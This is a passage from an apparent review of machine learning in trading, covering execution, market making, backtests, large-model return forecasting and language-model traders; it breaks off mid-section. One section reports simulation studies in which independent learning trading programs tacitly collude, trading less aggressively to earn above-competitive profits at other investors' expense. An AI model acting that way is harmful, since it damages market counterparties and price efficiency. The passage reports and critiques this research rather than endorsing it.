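Simulators replace the recorded traders with simulated ones that can respond to the algorithm's orders. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in which the rates of new orders, cancellations and trades at each price depend on the length of the queue there. When the best queue empties, the price can move and new queues form. The rates came from data on France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012.

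Their program had ten minutes to buy 25 units, each the size of an average order. Every 25 seconds it could buy all the shares at the best ask or none of them, and the last version could also buy half. The table shows the average shortfall per unit in ticks over 20,000 simulated orders.

| Strategy | Shortfall in ticks |
|---|---|
| Even-paced schedule | 1.46 |
| Half the shares on sale, at every second decision | 1.37 |
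| Learned, using time, inventory and the best ask price | 1.54 |
| Also using the number of shares at the best ask | 1.30 |
| Also using the number of shares at the best bid | 1.16 |
| Also able to buy half the shares on sale | 1.04 |

The simplest learned policy did worse than an even-paced schedule that ignores the market, but the best one cost 29% less than that schedule and 24% less than the best fixed rule. Unlike in the 2006 study, information about both queues helped, because the program could wait for a favourable moment. More freedom of action also helped, and *Benchmarking deep reinforcement learning approaches to trade execution* (2025) likewise found that the most effective method had the freest choice of actions.

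The program also beat the benchmarks when Espana and colleagues changed how the simulated price responds to an empty queue. But every version of the market came from the same simulator, in which the price tends to fall back after a purchase empties the best ask. A buyer who pauses can therefore save money, and would save less in a real market where prices fell back less. The simulator also has no traders who try to detect a large buyer and buy before it does.

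Other simulators include traders with their own strategies. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, trained a program to divide its shares between market and limit orders. It beat standard benchmarks in markets with random traders, traders who respond to queue imbalance, and one strategic trader with its own position to buy or sell. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) criticises detailed order-book simulators for needing many structural assumptions, and instead fits a model of price impact to a year of minute-by-minute data on hundreds of US shares. This model requires fewer assumptions about individual traders, but it cannot show whether a particular limit order would fill.

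*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tested language models on the same task, giving them random orders for 100 to 10,000 shares to complete within 10 to 60 minutes. The gains from the paper's method were statistically significant with one model and borderline with GPT-5.4.

Average cost is an incomplete measure in all these tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) points out that a policy with a lower average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. Espana and colleagues' best program left shares unbought in 0.045% of cases, and they charged it for a final purchase of the remaining shares.

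### Quoting prices as a market maker

A market maker has no fixed quantity to trade, but it accumulates shares whenever more people sell to it than buy from it. Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published the standard rule for managing this inventory in 2008. The market maker first calculates a reservation price r, the price at which it would be indifferent between buying and selling one more unit:

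r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

It then places its bid and ask at equal distances from r, separated by

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k)

Here s is the mid-price and q is the inventory, which is negative if the market maker has sold shares it does not own. The risk aversion is γ, the variance of the price per unit of time is σ², and T − t is the time until trading ends. The parameter k measures how quickly the chance of a fill drops as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

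The order book in the first section has a mid-price of $20.005. With prices in cents, inventory in lots of 100 shares, γ = 0.1, σ²(T − t) = 4 and k = 1.5, the spread is 0.4 + 1.29 = 1.69 cents. With no inventory, the market maker bids about $19.997 and asks $20.013. If it holds three lots, r falls by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 cents, which lowers the bid to $19.985 and the ask to $20.001. The ask is now below the mid-price, so the market maker gives up some profit to sell its shares sooner.

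These quotes are impossible on an exchange where prices move in whole cents, and the rule does not account for queues. It also assumes that the next price change is unrelated to who has just traded, so it leaves out adverse selection, as the careless backtest described earlier did.

A learned policy can use information that the formula leaves out. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained a program to place orders of different sizes at several prices at once, and to use market orders when necessary, while controlling its inventory. They tested it in three simulated markets. In one, all the other traders act at random. In the other two, some traders respond to the current queue imbalance or its recent trend, so a fill can signal that the price is about to move against the program. A program can earn the spread in the random market without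 learning to avoid bad fills, so its profits there are weak evidence of how it would perform in a real market.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) warns that simulations that leave out queues, latency and bursts of volatility distort a market maker's costs and profits. Execution studies have the same problem, but it is worse for market making, where the whole profit may be a fraction of a cent per share.

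### Evidence from live orders

Some banks use reinforcement learning on real orders, though the AFM found none at the four trading firms it studied. The Canadian bank RBC launched Aiden, an execution system trained this way, in October 2020. Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020) includes the bank's statement, given without figures, that Aiden significantly reduced slippage under a "standardized evaluation framework". In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, James Hilton of RBC later described a version for Britain and Europe that uses more than 200 inputs and adjusts its behaviour within set limits, but he gave no results either. *Goldman improves execution 'by 50%' with new algos* reports that Goldman Sachs told Risk.net that neural networks and other AI tools had improved its execution quality by half over six months, measured partly against clients' expectations.

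RBC's claim concerns slippage against VWAP, the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by size. This measure can hide part of the cost of a large sale, because a sale that pushes the price down also lowers the average it is compared with. Implementation shortfall would include the whole fall, because it compares the sale with the price when the decision to trade was made.

The best published live trial is older and did not test a learning algorithm. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, analysed an experiment by AHL Partners (also called Man AHL). During 2016, AHL randomly assigned orders in ten share-index futures markets to a human trader or an algorithm. The data cover 2,271 orders within a set range of sizes.

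Method A cost about 1.11 basis points less than method B. If the two methods had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap this large about 1% of the time. Only two of the ten markets showed a clear difference individually, and both favoured A. Method A also took roughly three times as long to complete an order, so part of its advantage may be the saving from trading more slowly that Almgren and Chriss describe. AHL did not disclose which method was the algorithm.

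Such a trial can show that the choice of method caused the difference in cost, which a backtest cannot do. It assigns orders at random, so neither method systematically receives easier ones. The orders also face real queues, delays and competitors, and the analysis needs no model of how prices move. The trial is close to the ideal comparison from the first section, in which the same firm trades with and without the model, but it cannot show that the advantage will last.

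If results varied as much as they did in Espana and colleagues' simulation, a trial would also need about 570 orders for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between their best program and the even-paced schedule. Large brokers and funds have that many orders, so the lack of published trials of learning algorithms is due more to secrecy than to difficulty.

AHL's average cost was roughly 0 to 2 basis points per order, which makes some simulated savings hard to believe. The CFA Institute published a test in which a learning program beat an even-paced schedule in about two-thirds of simulations, by around 20 basis points on average, or nearly $10,000 on a $5 million sale of an S&P 500 fund. That is at least ten times what AHL typically paid in total to trade index futures. Either the simulation greatly overstated the cost of the even-paced schedule, or the program learned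 to time price moves that were predictable only in the simulation.

Realistic savings can still be worthwhile. A fund that trades 20 times its capital in a year would gain about 0.2% of that capital by saving 1.11 basis points on each trade.

### Learning traders that stop competing

All these tests put one learning program in a market of simpler traders. When several programs learn at once, they can all become more profitable without any of them forecasting better.

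Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises by 8 cents and each earns $16. This is the competitive outcome, because neither can earn more by changing only their own order. If each buys only 300, the price rises by 6 cents and each earns $18. But then either could buy 450 and earn $20.25, leaving the other with $13.50. The chance to earn more this way normally keeps them competing.

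Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market in which traders face a similar temptation. Each period, a few informed traders receive information about the value of a new asset and trade it. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price to limit both its inventory costs and its pricing errors.

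Each informed trader is a separate program that uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, and updates one entry after each trade. The state consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The programs experiment often at first and less over time. They cannot communicate, and they have no information about whom they are trading against. Across a wide range of settings, they learned to trade cautiously on their information and earned more than the competitive profit.

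Dou and colleagues found two ways trading programs can come to collude. The first, which they call collusion through "artificial intelligence", occurs when there is little random trading and many investors ignore news. Each program can then infer from the price how aggressively the others traded. The programs trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so a program that breaks the pattern faces tougher competition in the next period.

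When prices are too noisy for that, the cause is a learning error they call "artificial stupidity". If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program underestimates its value and seldom tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. If the trade does well through good luck, the program repeats it and the estimate falls to a realistic level. Over time, programs abandon too many aggressive strategies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that programs trained on similar data may make the same errors.

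Koulouris and Campajola found a related pattern in execution. They trained ten pairs of programs to sell the same asset over ten periods. In every pair, both programs had lower costs than in the competitive outcome because they sold less at the start. The researchers then forced one program to make a larger first sale, which would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other program sold more over the next four periods, and in all 10,000 test cases this cost the first program more than it had gained.

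However, the extra selling was less than a tenth of a unit per period, from a starting position of 100. The programs could detect and respond to such small changes because the simulated price had almost no random movement. Ordinary price noise would probably hide them. Koulouris and Campajola suggest testing stronger noise and more traders next.

They also address an older objection, that programs can earn high profits simply because they explored too little to find the competitive strategy. Their programs tried actions on both sides of the competitive ones throughout training. But the objection is largely correct for Dou and colleagues' noisy markets, and their own explanation is much the same. There, a better-trained competitor could trade more aggressively and take the profit.

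Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say there is no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about blame, and perhaps about the law, but other investors face the same prices whatever the behavior is called. A more serious objection is that a handful of simple programs in a market with fixed rules may not resemble real trading firms, which change their models often and face new competitors. In the two-trader example, a third trader who also buys 300 shares cuts each trader's profit from $18 to $9. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the technology is in use, but their evidence of collusion comes only from simulations.

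If this happened in real markets, machine learning could produce extra profit that remains after costs and lasts for years, but it would not be a forecasting edge. The two traders have the same information about the share whether they earn $16 or $18. They earn the additional $2 by using that information less, which leaves the price further from the share's value at the expense of the people who sell to them. Unlike an edge, which comes from something competitors lack, this profit lasts only if competitors behave the same way.

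## Backtests of strategies that hold positions for hours to months

Anyone can buy decades of daily and monthly share prices, so outsiders can test slower strategies without a trading firm's private records. They use backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed on past data. Replaying old prices is less misleading for these strategies than in tests of trade execution, because a modest order once a month has little effect on what other traders do next. Machine-learning backtests often show very large profits, but much of the profit disappears when researchers subtract realistic costs, exclude shares that are hard to trade, or look only at recent years.

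### Ranking stocks by predicted return

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. At the end of each month, the researcher collects facts about every stock, such as its past return, its size and figures from its accounts.
2. A model trained on earlier years turns these facts into a forecast of each stock's return over the next month.
3. The simulated fund buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, in the hope of buying them back for less.
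4. A month later, the researcher records the difference between the two groups' returns, and the fund rebalances using new forecasts.

The fund buys and sells short equal amounts of stock, so a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out. It makes money if the stocks it bought do better than the stocks it sold short.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu ran the best-known test of this design in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020). They used nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. Each stock had 94 characteristics, which they combined with eight economic indicators and a set of industry labels to get 920 inputs. They trained the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings, and tested the models on 1987 to 2016, refitting them once a year.

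| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, all 920 inputs | −3.46% |
| Linear regression on size, book value relative to price, and past return | 0.16% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Neural network with five hidden layers | 0.36% |

R-squared here compares a model's errors with those of a forecast of zero for every stock. The large linear regression did worse than the zero forecast because it fitted noise in the training data. The trees and networks did better than the small regression, mainly because they can represent interactions between inputs. Making the network deeper than three layers did not help.

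Gu and colleagues then backtested trades based on the forecasts. With more money in larger companies, a four-layer network earned 2.26% a month and had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-input regression. Giving every stock the same weight raised the network's ratio to 2.45 but put much more of the money into tiny companies.

### How an R-squared of 0.4% becomes 2% a month

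An R-squared of 0.4% means a correlation of about 0.063 between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a stock's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10%. Well-calibrated forecasts then have a standard deviation of 0.063 × 10% = 0.63%. If the forecasts are bell-shaped, the top tenth are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the middle and the bottom tenth are 1.75 below. The expected gap between the two groups is

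2 × 1.75 × 0.63% = 2.2% a month

Such a forecast is nearly useless for a single stock. A stock in the top tenth has an expected return about 1.1% above average but still does worse than average in about 46% of months. The fund profits because it holds many stocks, so the forecast errors partly cancel.

If the errors were independent and each group held 100 stocks, the gap would have a standard deviation of 1.4% a month and the Sharpe ratio would be 5.4. The actual standard deviation was 5.8%. Stocks with similar forecasts tend to move together, and weighting by size puts much of the money into a few large companies, so the strategy made far fewer independent bets than the number of stocks it held.

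### Daily trading and statistical arbitrage

Krauss, Do and Huck (2017) tested a daily trading strategy in *Deep neural networks, gradient-boosted trees, random forests*. Their models used 31 past returns, over periods of 1 to 240 days, to estimate each S&P 500 stock's chance of beating the median stock the next day. The simulated portfolio bought the ten stocks with the highest chance and shorted the ten with the lowest. The researchers trained the models on 750 trading days, simulated trading over the next 250, and repeated this from 1992 to 2015.

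In a backtest by Krauss and colleagues, a strategy that averaged the predictions of a neural network, gradient boosting and a random forest earned 0.45% a day before costs. They assumed that each purchase or sale cost 0.05%. Replacing the long and short sides of the portfolio every day takes four such trades, so costs took 0.20% a day and left 0.25%. After costs, the strategy returned 73% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.81.

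Profits varied widely around the average. They were high until March 2001, more moderate until August 2008, and exceptionally high during the financial crisis, from September 2008 to December 2009. From January 2010 to October 2015, the strategy lost money after costs, so its gross return must have fallen below 0.20% a day. The crisis profits are also the least reliable, because spreads widened and US regulators temporarily banned short selling of financial stocks, while the backtest used the same 0.05% trading cost throughout.

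Statistical arbitrage extends the pairs trading that Morgan Stanley's group began in the 1980s. Instead of comparing two stocks, a trader removes the part of each stock's return that common factors explain, such as moves in the whole market or an industry. The remainder is the residual. Marco Avellaneda and Jeong-Hyun Lee (2010) added up each stock's recent residuals and calculated

s = (cumulative residual − its usual level) / its standard deviation

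The strategy bought a stock when s fell below −1.25, sold it short when s rose above 1.25, and closed the position as s moved back towards zero. *Graph-Informed Deep Factor Model for Statistical Arbitrage* (2026) calls this rule the reference for trading on residuals. One version had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.44 from 1997 to 2007, but only 0.9 from 2003 onwards.

Guijarro-Ordonez, Pelger and Zanotti replaced the fixed rule with a neural network in *Deep Learning Statistical Arbitrage*. The network receives 30 days of residuals for each stock. Convolutional layers like those in DeepLOB detect short patterns, a transformer combines them, and a final layer sets the position size. Training maximises the Sharpe ratio directly, so a forecast matters only if it improves the trades. In tests on large, liquid US stocks from 2002 to 2016, the main versions had Sharpe ratios above 3 before costs,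 far above those of the threshold rule on the same residuals.

### Costs and hard-to-trade shares

Suppose a fund has $100 of stocks bought and $100 sold short, and it replaces half of each side every month. It trades $200 a month, counting both purchases and sales. If each dollar traded costs 10 basis points, as it might for large companies, the monthly cost is 0.2% of $100. At 60 basis points, which is plausible for tiny companies, it is 1.2%. That would take more than half of the 2.26% a month that the four-layer network earned. The fund also has to pay to borrow the shares it sells short, and some may not be available to borrow.

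*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) found that deep-learning strategies made much of their money on stocks that are hard to trade and at times when trading was difficult. Leaving out the smallest companies, companies in financial distress or periods of high volatility reduced the profits considerably. Trading costs reduced them further, because the strategies traded often and some took extreme positions.

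The same study also has evidence in favour of machine learning. The signals remained profitable in recent years, and they worked for the stocks the fund bought, where trading is easier than in short selling. Large companies' stock returns are also somewhat predictable. Among the 1,000 largest stocks, Gu and colleagues found monthly R-squared values of roughly 0.5% to 0.7% for their tree and network models.

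A Canadian study by Najah Attig and Chahine Attig found a similar pattern. According to CFA Institute's *Machine Learning Improves Return Forecasting* (2026), their machine-learning portfolios had Sharpe ratios above 0.75, compared with about 0.30 for a linear benchmark. The forecasts worked best for small companies and for value stocks, which are cheap relative to measures such as book value. For large, liquid companies, linear models with a penalty on large coefficients did well. Complex models therefore had the largest advantage where trading costs the most, and a large fund could use little of that advantage.

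Researchers have responded by including trading costs in training. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, by Jensen, Kelly, Malamud and Pedersen, explains that models which ignore costs rely too much on short-lived signals in small stocks. Trading on a signal that predicts 0.3% over the next week, then disappears, loses money if a round trip costs 0.4%, whereas a signal that predicts 0.2% a month for a year can easily cover that cost. A model trained on returns after costs can learn to give the slower signal more weight.

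Guijarro-Ordonez and colleagues found that their strategy remained profitable when trained with trading and short-selling costs, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower. In *Attention Factors for Statistical Arbitrage*, Epstein, Wang, Choi and Pelger (2025) trained the factors and the trading rule together to maximise the Sharpe ratio after costs. On the largest US stocks over 24 years, their model had a Sharpe ratio above 4 before costs and 2.3 after them. *Graph-Informed Deep Factor Model for Statistical Arbitrage* objects that joint training makes it impossible to tell whether the factors or the trading rule produced the returns, though this would hardly matter to a fund.

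The Sharpe ratio of 2.3 is among the best results that already include costs, and it is close to 2.5, which *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* treated as roughly the highest plausible true ratio for strategies measured on daily returns. The costs are still assumptions, however. For instance, a backtest that charges a fixed fee per dollar gives a $1 million fund and a $10 billion fund the same return, although the larger fund's trades would move prices against it far more.

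### Profits that shrank

Olson, Nusair and Galariotis (2026) tested 12 models and three combinations of models on daily S&P 500 data from 1970 to 2024. The models used prices, volume, volatility and simple measures of investor sentiment. The researchers trained them on ten years of data at a time and updated them every two to five years. The strategy held the index when the forecast for the next day was positive, and US Treasury bills otherwise. The newsletter harbourfrontquant summarises the study in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for S&P 500 Return Prediction*.

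Returns were about 20% or more a year from 1970 to 1987, but only about 5% to 9% from 1988 to 2024, when costs often removed the profit. The three best methods were gradient boosting and two much simpler ones, logistic regression and a linear regression with penalties. The early profits may never have been available, because futures on the index began trading only in 1982. Before then, a trader would have had to buy and sell hundreds of separate stocks whenever the forecast changed.

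Gradient boosting also did not exist in the 1970s. The backtest shows what somebody with modern tools could have earned against traders who lacked them, not what those tools can earn now that competitors have them too. The 30-year test by Gu and colleagues has a milder form of the same problem. It starts in 1987 but uses 94 characteristics, many of which researchers published later, so a fund in 1987 would not have known which ones to collect. For example, the standard study of momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, appeared in 1993.

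In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. Average returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication than in the years the study used, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned 0.74% from then until publication and 0.42% afterwards.

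Few traders could have read the findings before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on how much of the original result was due to chance. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the strategy and traded on it. The remaining returns were higher for stocks that are costly or risky to trade. This fits the theory of Grossman and Stiglitz and the findings of Avramov and colleagues, since competitors remove the easiest profits first.

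### The best of many worthless strategies

A researcher who tries enough strategies will find one that worked in the past even if none has any value. Bailey and López de Prado give an approximation for how good the best one will look:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ σ × [(1 − g) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of unrelated strategies, σ is the standard deviation of their measured Sharpe ratios, g is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of outcomes below it. For worthless strategies, σ is about 1/√T when the Sharpe ratios are annualized, where T is the number of years of data.

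With 100 strategies, the term in square brackets is 0.42 × 2.33 + 0.58 × 2.68 = 2.53. Over five years, σ is 0.45, so the best of the 100 should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.13.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio in 5 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.70 |

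Gu and colleagues' network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over 30 years, almost twice what the best of 10,000 worthless strategies would reach over the same period, so luck in choosing the model is a poor explanation for the result. Luck would be a better explanation if the data covered only five years, because the best of 1,000 worthless variants, which a computer can test quickly, should then exceed 1.35. Trading costs and hindsight are more serious objections to the result.

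The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014, turns this comparison into a test:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (S − S₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × S + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × S²) )

S is the measured ratio per period, S₀ is the expected best ratio from worthless strategies, and n is the number of periods. Φ converts the result into a probability. The adjustment for skewness and kurtosis is the same as in the formula for minimum track record length.

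Suppose a researcher tries 100 strategies on ten years of monthly data and publishes the best, which has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.2. Per month, S is 0.346 and S₀ is 0.231. If returns are bell-shaped, the deflated ratio is 0.89, below the usual threshold of 0.95. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, S₀ would have been zero and the deflated ratio above 0.999. With 100 strategies tried and returns that have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated ratio drops to 0.82.

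The formula requires an accurate count of the strategies tried, which published papers seldom give. Variants of one idea are also not independent, so 1,000 closely related backtests may be equivalent to only 20 independent trials. One team's count also cannot include the failures of everyone else who searched the same data.

Keeping the test data separate from the training data reduces the problem. Researchers fit the model on one period, choose its settings on a later validation period, and test it once on a still later period. If they look at the test result, change the model and test again, the test data have become validation data. The periods also need a gap between them. If a model forecasts 20-day returns, the outcome of the last training example depends on prices up to 20 days later, so the next period should not start until those 20 days have passed. Even a careful split may fail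 with a pretrained language model, because its training data may include text about the test period.

### Whether very large models forecast better

The networks in Gu and colleagues' study had about 30,000 parameters and were trained on millions of monthly stock returns. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) went further in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, where they argued that models with more parameters than observations forecast returns better than simple ones. In a 2025 presentation, Bryan Kelly, who works at Yale and at the hedge fund AQR, advised, "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

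Kelly (2025) explains the reasoning in *The Virtue of Complexity*. Nobody knows the true formula that connects economic conditions with returns, so the researcher approximates it with P features and T observations. With few features, the approximation is poor. When P equals T, exactly one set of coefficients fits the training data perfectly, and these coefficients tend to be huge, which makes forecasts erratic. When P is much larger than T, many sets fit perfectly, and the researcher picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Adding features gives the researcher more sets to choose from, so the chosen coefficients shrink and forecasts become less erratic. The approximation also keeps improving, so under the theorem's assumptions, the strategy's expected return and Sharpe ratio rise with P.

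The theorem assumes that the features contain some predictability and that it is, on average, spread evenly among them. But forecasts can also improve with P when there is nothing to predict. In Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, the mathematics shows why. If the features are worthless, and similar in scale and uncorrelated, a model that fits the training data perfectly has an extra error of

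variance of returns / (P/T − 1)

The extra error equals the whole variance of returns when the model has twice as many features as observations, but only 0.1% of the variance when it has 1,000 times as many. The larger model does better because its forecast is almost the same as the average past return.

#### Twelve months of data and 12,000 features

Kelly and colleagues forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They used 15 familiar predictors, including interest rates, inflation, dividends relative to prices, and the previous month's return. To get thousands of features from these, they took random weighted sums and passed each through a sine or cosine. The model then fitted a linear regression to the features, with a penalty z on large coefficients (ridge regression):

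coefficients = (z × I + average of S S′)⁻¹ × (average of S × next month's return)

S is the list of features, S′ is the same list written as a row, and I is the identity matrix. Each month, the strategy took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. The largest model had 12,000 features and trained on only the previous 12 months. The strategy's results improved as features were added, as the theorem predicted, and its yearly Sharpe ratio reached about 0.4. Its alpha relative to holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9.

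The result drew a quick response. By August 2025, at least six papers had challenged it, according to Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. The most damaging objection came from Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. He showed that with so many features, the forecast is approximately a weighted average of the 12 past returns. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to today's:

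similarity = e^(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of predictors. Most of the predictors change slowly, so recent months are the most similar. Suppose d is 0.4 for last month and 0.8 for a month half a year ago. The similarities are 0.73 and 0.28, so last month's return generally gets more weight. If the predictors become twice as volatile, the distances double and the similarities fall to 0.28 and 0.006, which makes the position smaller.

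The model therefore buys after the market has risen and reduces its position when conditions are volatile. Nagel reproduced most of the large model's abnormal return with a simple rule that gives the last 12 returns steadily declining weights and divides the result by the volatility of the predictors.

He then tested whether the model had learned that momentum was profitable. He added an artificial component to past returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The model kept buying after rises and lost money, though a model that learns from its data should have reversed its trades. The strategy also did nearly as well as before when he replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent and volatile but lacked most of the originals' forecasting information.

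Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the last 12 months. The table shows yearly Sharpe ratios. All the large models have 12,000 features and use the penalty that worked best in the original study.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market throughout | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Position set by the last 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
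| Large model with an intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Large model without an intercept, as in the original | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| The same, with the average of each feature removed | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The original model had no intercept, the constant that lets a regression reproduce the average return. Its features could serve as one because they hardly change within 12 months. When Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average, the features could no longer do this, and most of the performance disappeared.

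The original version's alpha relative to the market had a t-statistic of 3.02 over the whole period, but only 1.32 after 1975. Also controlling for the 12-month average reduced the full-period t-statistic to 1.81. Guo and colleagues then used past data to select the penalty for the model with an intercept. This procedure selected the largest available penalty in 48% of months, which made the model's forecast almost equal to the average.

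#### The replies and what remains open

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or evidence. They distinguish "nominal" complexity, the number of parameters, from "effective" complexity, which depends on how strongly the penalty restrains those parameters. They also object that Nagel's momentum rule summarizes their results after the fact, and that nobody had previously proposed it as a strategy.

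That is a fair defence against the charge that the strategy was already known, but it does not explain why the model kept buying after rises in data where doing so lost money. The objection also does not apply to Guo and colleagues' benchmark, because forecasters had used the average past return for decades.

The models use random features, so each draw of random weights gives a different model. Daniel Buncic found that large models lose their advantage if the researcher averages the forecasts from many draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a large model. Their reply is reasonable, but it also means a trader can get the same benefit by averaging small models.

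The dispute is now about how much a model could learn in principle. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates that a perfect model could explain at least about 20% of the variation in US market returns, although the models it tested had negative R-squared values. It concludes that returns may be highly predictable by a formula that is extremely hard to learn. Traders could not use that predictability until a model had learned the formula.

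Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, finds that models with random features can beat a forecast of zero in many settings, but only with a large enough penalty, and that weaker signals require larger penalties. If the relationship between predictors and returns changes after training, the model needs a stronger initial signal. If the signal weakens after training, adding features increases the damage. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) studies such changes using Kelly and colleagues' method with 600 features and 12 months of data, and finds that the results depend heavily on the period and the model's settings.

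Both sides accept that a model with far more parameters than observations can make sensible forecasts, and other researchers have reproduced the original Sharpe ratio. Nagel's artificial data provide nearly conclusive evidence that the model, when trained on 12 months of data, applies a form of momentum whether or not momentum works, though Kelly and Malamud have not conceded this. Since 1975, the strategy has had a lower Sharpe ratio than holding the market and no statistically significant alpha.

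It is still unclear whether very large models are better at ranking individual stocks. *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that models with more factors than training observations beat simpler ones by a large margin. Kelly reports similar results using 130 characteristics of US stocks from 1963 to 2021. Nagel shows that part of his criticism also applies here, because with a short training period the closest match for a stock today is often the same stock a month ago. But he accepts that a model can also learn from other stocks with similar characteristics, so it may need fewer years of data than a model that forecasts only the market.

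## Language models as traders: backtests and live contests

The backtests described so far used prices, company accounts and other numbers. A language model can also use the news. The simplest way to trade with one is to have it score a headline as good or bad for a company's shares, and then to buy or sell according to a fixed rule. A researcher can ask a model for strategy ideas and the code to test them. A model can also act as an agent that receives prices and an account balance and decides what to trade.

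There is little public evidence on how much the models help researchers. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, reported that better mathematical ability had made newer models plausible research assistants. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) tests models on designing whole strategies. The finished strategy can run without the language model, so the model's speed doesn't matter. But a model can generate thousands of strategies in a day, so some will look good by luck. Its training data may also include information about which strategies worked in the past, in which case a backtest on those years will overstate how well its suggestions work.

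### Speed

A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A GPU normally has to read all 14 gigabytes from memory to produce each word, which takes nearly 5 milliseconds at 3 terabytes a second. The fastest FPGA in the STAC tests produced a forecast from a small network in less than 1/2,000 of that time.

In September 2026 a developer published the decision times of a trading bot built on Jev, a fast AI model. Most were between 70 and 170 milliseconds, according to Wallstreetcn's *号称"逆天"的Jev模型*. The bot lost money in a simulated run in which it repeatedly switched between buying and selling a cryptocurrency, with a stated confidence of 76% to 91%, while the price moved by about 0.1%.

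A language model is therefore far too slow to win a race for an outdated quote, but a tenth of a second hardly matters for a position held all day. A market maker could also use a language model to monitor the news in the background and adjust the limits that an FPGA applies, as in the earlier cancellation example.

### Trading on headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested headline scoring on 4,123 US companies. They later extended the data to 159,137 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. The main model was a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have been trained on later events. They prompted it to act as a financial expert and score each headline 1 if it was good for the share price in the short term, −1 if it was bad and 0 if the effect was uncertain.

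A data vendor's software scored the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 scored it as bad news because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

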